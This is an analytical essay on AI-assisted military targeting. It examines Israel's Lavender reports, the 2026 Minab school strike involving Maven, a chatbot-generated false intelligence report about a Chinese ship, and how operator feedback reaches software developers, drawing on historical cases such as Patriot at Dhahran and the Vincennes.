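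Six intelligence officers spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, about the use of Lavender after October 2023. One recalled superiors shouting at them for more targets. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army approved wide use of its lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

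That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who had inherited a fighter's phone. In the terms used earlier, d was close to zero for many of the errors that mattered, and longer reviews of the same kind would not have raised it much. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The officers also said the army sometimes used a broader definition of a militant that included police and civil defence workers. Commanders can therefore get more targets by changing what the tool looks for, without asking analysts to work faster.

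The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that decisions took only seconds. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely establish what part such a tool played in a particular strike.

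The two sides may be describing different things. An army can require independent examination while some of its officers, under pressure, spend 20 seconds on each name. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that this is the usual failure, in which people keep the formal power to veto a target but have incentives that make a real veto unlikely. They too put the share of legitimate targets at about 90 per cent, citing the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey. That figure may come from the same sample, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

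Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, developed much of this technology. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that senior Israeli officers disagreed about whether AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny. Former commanders told the paper that the unit's focus on technology had made it harder for analysts to raise warnings with senior officers before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023.

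There are reasons to be cautious about blaming technology for the failure. The New York Times had reported a year earlier that an analyst in the unit warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured attack plan. A colonel read her warning and dismissed the plan as imaginary. This kind of failure, in which a warning reaches someone with authority who does not believe it, is much older than AI. The critics were also speaking after a disaster, when many people had reasons to blame someone else's reforms.

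### The case for speed

Supporters of faster adoption can accept that output targets discourage checking and still argue that delay also causes harm. While a tool undergoes more tests, soldiers keep using the method it would replace. Suppose analysts working by hand get 5 per cent of identifications wrong, and a new tool with ordinary checking would reduce this to 3 per cent. If they make 10,000 identifications a year, a year's delay causes 200 extra errors. Hegseth made a similar argument about weapons in general when he said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". On the battlefield, delay can do more direct harm, because a launcher may fire while analysts spend an hour discussing it.

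People also make fatal mistakes without AI. In August 2021 an American drone crew and its support staff mistook an aid worker's car in Kabul for a bomber's, and the resulting strike killed ten civilians. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a permanent red team, a critic whose job is to attack a plan, to test every target recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The AI could remind a commander of a similar strike that went wrong, or of an ally who would object. The essay acknowledges that existing reviews cannot keep up with AI-supported targeting, and calls on governments to redesign the reviews instead of slowing the tools down.

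Removing barriers may help feedback directly. Hegseth's list of barriers includes slow security approvals and restrictions on data sharing. If an engineer corrects a model in a week but the unit waits six months for permission to install the new version, the approval process prolongs the errors.

Wider use should also reveal rare faults sooner. If a fault affects one output in 10,000, a unit that sees 100 outputs a day will meet it about once in 100 days, while 100 such units will together meet it about once a day. But the fault comes to light only if somebody recognises and reports it, and every unit that does not recognise it is exposed to its effects.

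Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One drawback of such rapid updates is that an operator who has spent two months learning when a model fails may find that much of her knowledge no longer applies, although the new model may have fewer faults to learn.

The claim that AI makes strikes more precise is harder to assess. Küsters and Conradie see no evidence that it has reduced civilian casualties in practice, and think high volume and speed can cancel the benefit by leaving too little time to catch errors. Deaths could rise even if accuracy improves. For example, a force that makes 100 strikes with a 10 per cent error rate hits 10 wrong targets. If AI cuts the rate to 4 per cent but allows 500 strikes, the force hits 20. Supporters can reply that the extra strikes may shorten the war and save more lives than they take, but nobody can observe how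 the war would have gone without them.

### What would separate the two views

An experiment could test whether measures of speed and use weaken challenge. Researchers would randomly assign similar units to three groups for an exercise. Commanders would judge one group by speed and use of AI, another by those measures plus confirmed errors caught, and the third by none of these. The researchers would plant wrong outputs and count how many each group caught, as well as how many correct outputs it rejected. They would need to keep the tool and the workload the same, or a better model could hide a fall in vigilance.

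If the group judged by speed and use caught as many planted errors as the others, the worry about incentives would look exaggerated. If it caught fewer, commanders would still have to weigh the missed errors against the time saved. If the group credited for finding errors caught more without becoming much slower, commanders would have a remedy that adds little delay.

Exercises cannot show whether wider use leads to better tools. To find out, the armed forces would have to record how long developers take to fix a fault after the first report, and whether errors per 1,000 outputs then fall in units that never reported it. They would also need independent reviewers to examine random samples of accepted and rejected nominations, because a review of only the strikes that went wrong would miss targets that analysts rejected by mistake.

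The Navy could start with office work. Its commands already log how long tasks take with and without AI. It could ask half the commands to also log the errors they find, and have someone else check a sample of finished documents from both halves.

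## What happened to warnings and lessons in the AI-supported operations of 2026?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. An American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site was changing, but their note never reached the people who chose the targets. That spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false claim about it, but officials caught the mistake in time.

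Almost everything the public knows about these two cases comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg and CNN did much of the original reporting and many other outlets summarised it, so articles that agree may rely on the same three or four people. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not released its own report on Minab.

### The school and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Images from December 2025 appear to show many people playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), the Chinese state news agency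 Xinhua's summary of a CNN report.

Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The local prosecutor gave the same numbers, so the two counts may not be independent. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some of the names on lists of the dead with names on body bags and caskets. In March an Iranian-American journalist objected, in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on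 Iranian school*, that only sources tied to the regime had confirmed any total.

### Where the warnings went

American forces had several chances to learn that the building was a school.

| Information | Where it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New walls, separate entrances and a play area, visible by 2018 | Satellite images | Analysts reviewed the site several times, but nobody corrected its record |
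| An analyst's note about the changes, 2019 | An intelligence tool with no link to the target database | It did not reach commanders |
| The school's entry in Iranian business listings | The public internet | Nobody added it to the record |
| Alerts that records on Iranian targets were out of date | The target databases | Senior commanders approved strikes anyway |

The main target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one, and that Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

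The analyst who wrote the 2019 note did what advocates of speaking up ask people to do. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone discouraged or punished the analyst, who may well have believed that writing the note was enough. More psychological safety would therefore not have helped much. The two systems lacked a link, or a person whose job was to carry such notes from one to the other.

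The people who reviewed the site later had less excuse, because they could have looked at recent images. But they started from a record that listed it as a military facility. The New Indian Express reported that confidence in that label stayed high as the target passed from intelligence staff to imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Four or five reviewers who all trust the same record provide little more assurance than one. An old label that has survived several reviews may even look more reliable than a new one.

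People in authority apparently did see the alerts. CNN's sources said that both databases marked information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. A senior officer had to approve any such target before it went on the strike list, according to *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian account of the same story. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders went ahead despite the alerts, and two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason.

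Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts could not update every record in time, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the greatest threat to American forces. This order made sense if the main danger was an Iranian missile, but it was poor for protecting civilians, because a building in a town can change its use while its coordinates stay the same.

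An alert that appears on many records also gives little information about any one of them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry such an alert, and comparing an old image with a new one takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours, or one ten-hour shift for ten analysts. That work would be well worth doing to avoid a strike on a school, but a commander in a hurry sees 400 identical alerts and no particular reason to stop for any of them. Staff could have used the 2019 note to decide which record to open first.

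Other checks might have helped. It is unclear whether anyone asked for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this for strikes on the first day of a campaign. No one from the civilian-harm team at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed the site. The team maps the civilians around a target and suggests safer ways to strike it, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the cuts only partly explained the lack of a review, because someone had also decided to leave the team out of the planning. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

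### Old records or AI speed?

Less than three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who keep the target lists. The base at Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and that even an internet search might have turned up the school.

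Accounts differ on how much the AI did. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside the Maven Smart System and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents, and Maven as the part that can suggest targets. Bloomberg's sources said that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and that it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. None of these accounts shows that AI labelled the site as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had already given the school building that label when it passed the data to Centcom.

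Bloomberg's later reporting, however, makes it harder to rule out that the software contributed to the error. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

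Even if Palantir is right about its contract, the staff's expectation may have contributed to the strike. An analyst who thinks the software checks the age of every record will take the absence of a flag to mean that the record is current. This is an omission error, a form of automation bias. Correcting a false statement by the software would not have helped these users, because they had misunderstood which checks it made.

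The Bloomberg and CNN accounts do not fully agree. If the databases carried alerts about old records, part of the targeting system was flagging stale data, as the Centcom staff expected it to. The alerts may not have appeared on the Maven screens these staff used, or different people may have seen them, but the public accounts do not establish which. The answer matters a great deal for preventing a repeat, because the remedy is to change the software if the alerts were missing, or how commanders behave if they were ignored.

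Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, puts more weight on speed. She acknowledges that most people blame human error for Minab, but argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) that the strike shows the danger of acting quickly on faulty intelligence. The United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days, which she says is more than in the first six months of bombing Islamic State.

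Only part of this hurry came from AI. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and the collapse of negotiations shortly beforehand left only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. But Maven made the demand easier to meet. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check that they fitted an operation's aims, and much of that work now took minutes. Centcom could have used the hours it saved to recheck old records.

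The two explanations are compatible. People let the record go out of date, which made an error more likely. The pace of planning then reduced the chance that anyone would find the error before the launch. A slower force without AI might still have hit the school, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. To show that AI speed was decisive, investigators would need evidence that staff would have examined this record if they had had more time.

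The same law applies whichever explanation is right. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

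### The Chinese ship

American forces acted on outdated information at Minab, and in the case of the Chinese ship they nearly acted on information that had never been true. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story of the ship incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four sources familiar with the episode.

An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The underlying intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot's answer combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

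The US military prepared to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and an armed team getting ready to board. One source said the report "almost started a war". Officials stopped the operation after they looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other". Officials are used to trusting such documents, as Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, points out. Readers of a standard report normally assume that a trained person has weighed the evidence and stands behind the conclusion. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, an officer might have asked about the source of the claim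 about nuclear parts, but the second use of AI removed this sign of where the claim came from and added no evidence.

The format also hid that the report had, in effect, one source. The chatbot had inferred the link between the intercepted communications and the public information, but a reader could mistake them for two kinds of evidence supporting each other. A reader could test the claim only by going back to the manifest and the intercepts, and a report in the usual form gives little reason to do that.

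It is not publicly known why officials took a closer look. They may have been following a routine, since boarding a Chinese ship could set off a conflict and such an operation would probably go through several senior people. If so, the routine worked, but it would not protect the many smaller decisions that never get such attention. Alternatively, one officer may have happened to find the claim odd. In that case the military was lucky, and the next false report might get through.

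TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is also unclear what checks the report went through before it circulated, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of product affects who should hear about the error, because different people may be responsible for fixing government tools and commercial models. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with "a coat of paint" on top.

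The incident was an unusually clear near miss, because both the wrong output and the chain of people who accepted it are known. Other units could learn from it, but only if somebody tells them about it. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, similar errors have appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools became common. Organisations use different systems under different rules, with no shared guidelines. Some officials said that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and several sources worried that younger analysts, who are used to chatbots, question them less. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count of false reports with and without AI. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that one source told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the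 loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

### What Central Command changed

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Some Centcom staff had apparently believed that Maven did something like this before the strike.

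Such a check could plausibly have saved the school. A program can compare every fixed target with a recent image and a public map, and it checks the last target as thoroughly as the first. Albergotti explains that the military already had software for comparing satellite images, but that reviewers would normally send it a target only after noticing something odd. Running the check on every target would remove the need for a reviewer to become suspicious first.

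How well the check works is unknown. The claim about anomalies comes from one anonymous person, who gave no number and did not say how many errors the software missed. The check is also limited to the information it can reach. If the tool that held the 2019 note still has no link to Maven, the software cannot read the next such note, although it might detect a new fence in an image.

The checks will also create work for people. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software finds 8 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 990. Staff must examine about 58 targets to find the 8 wrong ones. If they are short of time, they may start to dismiss the flags, as commanders reportedly dismissed the databases' alerts. The two wrong targets that the software missed will also look safer because they have passed an additional check. Centcom could measure how serious these problems are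 by planting known errors in a practice target list.

The Pentagon has also refilled a handful of civilian-harm posts at Centcom to help with the Iran campaign. In October the command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, with technical experts and some foreign allies. Its spokesman told The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*) that the meeting reflected a focus that Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, had described to Congress. Neither step shows whether a civilian-harm adviser now sees each target before a strike.

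### Who has been able to learn from Minab?

The US military normally assesses a strike in up to three stages. The first two cover whether the weapon hit its target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant images and other intelligence to explain more fully what happened. Cohen (2026) reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and pointed to American responsibility, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike.

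Investigators had meanwhile interviewed service members involved in the attack. According to these sources, Centcom "locked down" what the investigators learned and let only a handful of officers see it, even though commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The Pentagon had replaced the third stage with a more thorough investigation, led by an officer from outside Centcom, because the two could not run at the same time. The officer submitted findings in April, but the failures went back years and involved many layers, so they needed further study. One of Cohen's sources disputed that the two reviews could not run at the same time.

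Investigations are worth protecting because witnesses may speak more freely if their words stay private, and because early findings can be wrong. But an organisation can share a lesson without sharing a witness's statement, and the US Air Force keeps its safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones for this purpose. In March, Centcom could have told every targeting cell to compare fixed sites with recent images, without naming anyone or deciding who was at fault. It may have done so privately, but no public account mentions such a message.

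One source suggested a political motive for not ordering the third stage, saying that leaders did not want a repeat of what happened in 2025. That year the Defense Intelligence Agency did the same kind of analysis of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and it contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Hegseth and the White House were angry, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The explanation is one person's account of other people's motives, but an analyst who watched those events could reasonably conclude that writing an unwelcome assessment is dangerous.

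Outsiders have learned even less. The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that the report would not appear before the congressional elections in November, although nobody had made a final decision on the date. Both houses of Congress drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to hand over the report. In October, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

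The Pentagon has also lost much of the staff who might have spread the lessons. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme that the Pentagon launched in 2022 and ended in 2025. It once had around 200 people, about 30 of them at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose job was to collect lessons on civilian harm and pass them between commands. Former staff said the administration had cut about 90 per cent of the programme and left most commands with one adviser at most. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Some of them had a stake in the programme, and nobody can test the claim directly. The effect on learning is clearer, because a single adviser at one command has little time to find out what went wrong at another.

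### Nobody may know which strikes used AI

An organisation cannot tell whether AI makes its strikes safer unless it knows which strikes used AI. When outsiders asked about American strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI was involved, according to Hehir. Without a record of which strikes used AI, investigators cannot work out the tool's error rate, and developers cannot trace a bad strike to a fault in a model.

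A case from Syria shows how long such information can take to come out. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, helicopters attacked a vehicle near the village of Barisha, killing two farm workers and blowing off the right arm of a third, who said they were on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A book by the journalist Katrina Manson first revealed in 2026 that Project Maven's software had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the case as part of a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

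The study is about Somalia, where American forces had fought armed groups for more than a decade. Maven's software arrived at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson. The US military keeps secret which strikes the software aided, so Shabibi could relate civilian harm only to the period when it was available. He found that harm increased after the software was introduced, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

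This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. American forces then struck more often, which could by itself explain the increase. Maven's own integration lead described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The software was also an early version, trained on drone footage, and did far less than the system Centcom used against Iran.

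The same problems would weaken a claim that AI had made the strikes in Somalia safer. Looser rules and more frequent attacks could also have hidden a real improvement. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Only the Pentagon could supply the necessary records, and its answer about Iraq does not establish whether it kept them.

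## How does what operators notice reach the people who build the tool?

At Minab, a warning about a changed building stayed in a system that the target planners did not use. Reports of a faulty tool can get lost in a similar way between its users and developers. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that many military accidents involving software start with this problem, often years earlier, because developers listen to operators too late.

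### Hearing from operators last

Ding criticises the "waterfall" method, which the American military has typically used to develop software. A contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system, finishing each step before starting the next. Operators mostly comment during the final tests, when changing the basic design would be slow and expensive. He cites research on military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage, long before those tests.

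Late feedback can lead to accidents in three ways. First, operators may get an interface that is confusing or easy to trigger by mistake. John Hawley recalled an early version of Patriot's controls so sensitive that an insect could change the settings. The Army had already paid for them, so soldiers had to use them. Second, developers may miss a weakness because they don't know how soldiers will run the system. Third, people may find a fault too late to redesign the system, as with some of the identification problems behind the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

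Normal-accident and high-reliability theorists concentrate on systems already in service. Ding looks at the period before a system enters service, which adds contractors and procurement officials to the people who might have prevented an accident.

### The timing fault at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Engineers had designed Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place, but this battery had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how the long running time contributed to the failure.

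Patriot's computer used a missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where it would appear next, then searched only a small area around that point. Its clock counted tenths of a second, which the computer converted into seconds. A tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as a third can't be in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. Each tenth was therefore just under a ten-millionth of a second too short. After one hour, the calculated time was 0.0034 seconds behind, which moved the search area by about 7 metres. After 100 hours, it was 0.34 seconds behind and the search area was off by 687 metres.

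Israeli data showed that the area shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. The shift grew steadily, so it would reach 50 per cent, the point at which Patriot lost its target, after about 20 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

| February 1991 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11th | The Patriot project office in Alabama received the Israeli data |
| 16th | It released corrected software |
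| 21st | It warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long |
| 25th | The Scud hit the barracks |
| 26th | The corrected software reached Dhahran |

The data came from Israel because American commanders had refused to attach recorders to their own batteries, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. Once the project office had the data, it took only five days to release a correction. But the soldiers did not get the information back in a form they could use. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough for the fault to matter, and they never worked out the 20-hour limit.

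Ding attributes the delay to the new software's low priority, while Army officials told GAO that wartime transport took time to arrange. Ding also thinks a better organisational culture could not have prevented the failure. This is hard to accept because an instruction to restart every eight hours would have let the battery track the missile with the old software. The project office could have seen the need for that instruction by asking how long the batteries were running.

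### What did the crew of the Vincennes get wrong?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that official investigators found the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied correct data, which the crew misread. On this view, the crew rejected a correct output because they expected an attack. The newspaper's editorial, *Tragedy Without Blame*, pointed out that at least one other American ship had the same information and read it correctly.

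Ding puts more blame on the display. Aegis did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out in combat by subtracting one altitude reading from another. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had used similar systems on ships in the Vietnam War and pushed in the 1970s for the display to include this information. He recalled "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The Navy met with his team once, for a few hours, to discuss the written requirements. Jaffe's story is the article's best evidence for the theory, because someone with experience at sea had identified a specific weakness more than a decade before the accident. But this is only his recollection, and he may also have asked for changes that would have made no difference.

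A third account fits neither view neatly. Aegis originally gave the airliner track number 4474. The computer then changed this to 4131, a number from another American ship, the USS Sides. It reused 4474 for a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew answered that it was descending. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* calls this answer true, "but for the wrong aircraft".

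If that is what happened, the crew accepted a correct output about the wrong aircraft. Jaffe's indicator would not have helped them, because it would have correctly shown 4474 descending. They needed an alert that the track number had changed. Ding argues that the designers should have foreseen this danger, but a normal-accident theorist could call it the kind of interaction that nobody foresees. Ding also mentions a simpler possibility, that someone misread the decreasing distance to the aircraft as decreasing altitude.

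The captain of the Sides had correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes, because the reputation of its Aegis radar led him to assume that the ship had a better picture than his own.

### Working around a touch screen

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's touch-screen steering was part of a navigation system that the Navy had ordered from Northrop Grumman in 2008 and modernised without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. Ding reports that operators regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and ignored fault messages they found hard to read. The captain could not understand some automated functions, so he often ran the system in backup mode. This removed safeguards and let crew members in different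 parts of the ship take over the steering. On the day of the collision they lost track of who controlled which propeller.

The crew had noticed that the system was difficult and had found ways to avoid its worst features. But designers learn nothing from a workaround, and this one created a new danger.

After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews and learned that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced plans to add physical throttles. Although the crews had asked for these, Ding found no evidence that sailors would take part in the redesign and expects more accidents unless they do. Investigators also found that the ship's crew were exhausted and had too little training on the system, so the interface was one of several causes.

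### The Kabul airlift, and whether four cases are enough

The fourth case is a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force used a planning tool to schedule flights out of Kabul as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software organisation, had developed the tool in short cycles with frequent comments from users. The tool began to fail intermittently as the evacuation grew to 2,627 flights, far more than it could handle. Within 12 hours engineers had made several fixes, testing them on a separate copy while liaison officers told them what planners needed. By contrast, the Air Force had given an earlier modernisation programme to Lockheed Martin in 2006, and a decade later the programme's developers still had little contact with users.

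Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that a mistake was more likely to send an aircraft to the wrong airport than to kill anyone. The fault was also easy to notice, because planners can see when a program won't load, whereas users get no such sign when an AI tool labels a tractor as a tank with high confidence.

Four cases can show that late feedback leaves dangerous faults in place, but not how much it raises the risk of an accident. All three accidents involved waterfall software, and the one success did not. If 95 per cent of American military systems came from waterfall programmes, three accidents picked at random would all involve such systems 86 per cent of the time (0.95³), even if waterfall development made accidents no more likely. Ding did not pick easy cases, though, because scholars had already used the three accidents to support the rival theories.

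The theory also needs to account for waterfall systems that worked safely and for systems that went wrong despite being developed closely with their users. The Maven Smart System may be an example of the latter. Soldiers helped shape it from early on, yet in 2026 some Central Command staff apparently believed that it would flag outdated intelligence, which it did not do. A stronger test would compare a system's accident rates per operating hour before and after a change in development methods. Aegis's planned move to continuous development could eventually make that comparison possible.

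### What the 18th Airborne Corps told its developers

Militaries have long repaired software where people use it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who described how programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter and how trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He thought software became reliable only through such repairs.

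When the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, it brought soldiers and company engineers together at exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, could set goals for each 90-day cycle instead of fixed requirements, so a complaint at one exercise could change what developers did before the next. Sometimes several companies competed on the same task. Another firm, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests, so the corps did not have to rely only on complaints.

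Besides reporting the algorithm that got worse as the weather changed, soldiers told the engineers which features helped and which frustrated them. Probasco thinks this contact probably explains why officers praise Maven's interface and its fit with their usual procedures. The corps' deputy commander was also critical, giving Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

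Other problems were less likely to reach the developers. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by how efficiently the corps could target. It did extremely well by that measure, with about 20 people matching a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders now hope for 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. With 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Developers whose customer measures efficiency will hear a lot about delays, but may hear much less about false targets that nobody noticed.

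Exercises can reveal some of those errors because the organisers know where they put the practice targets. In war, nobody has a list of the true targets to check against. A firing range also has few of the farms, schools and businesses that make a real target hard to identify.

Close contact between users and engineers is hard to extend to a whole military. CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a program of record that year. That status normally brings steadier funding, which the corps' version had lacked. But if one field engineer can keep in touch with 50 users, Maven's 100,000 users would need 2,000 engineers, so most units will have to send written reports to people they have never met.

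### Direct contact in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers reach engineers even more directly, especially about drones. Many units deal with manufacturers themselves, send them complaints and video through messaging apps, and modify drones in their own workshops. They have little choice, because Russian jamming means a radio link that works one month may fail the next. Engineers often change frequencies or software within weeks. Delta, Ukraine's digital battlefield map, also grew out of soldiers and volunteer programmers working together.

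Most accounts of this cooperation come from soldiers, officials and companies with products to sell, and there is little systematic data on how many reported faults were fixed. The cooperation also works best for failures that the operator sees at once. A pilot whose video disappears knows something is wrong and has a strong reason to complain. But if recognition software marks a civilian van as a military truck and the drone destroys it, the strike may look like a success on video, and the manufacturer may even add the video to the training data as a correct example.

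### The people in between

A soldier may know only that a model is "useless at dusk". Someone has to find out whether the camera, the model or a setting is causing the problem, and who can change it. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) call these people integrators in *Integrators at war*. Integrators fit an AI system into an existing organisation, and they include project managers, systems engineers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. An integrator might have noticed, for example, that the tool holding the 2019 note about Minab had no link to the target database.

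Integrators need to understand both sides, but often have less power than the users. A senior user can overrule an integrator, or dismiss one who works as an outside consultant. Müller and colleagues worry that this imbalance leads to "employee silence", in which people keep their doubts about a system to themselves. Their article is about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war and relies mainly on examples and earlier research, so it does not show how often integrators in targeting cells stay quiet.

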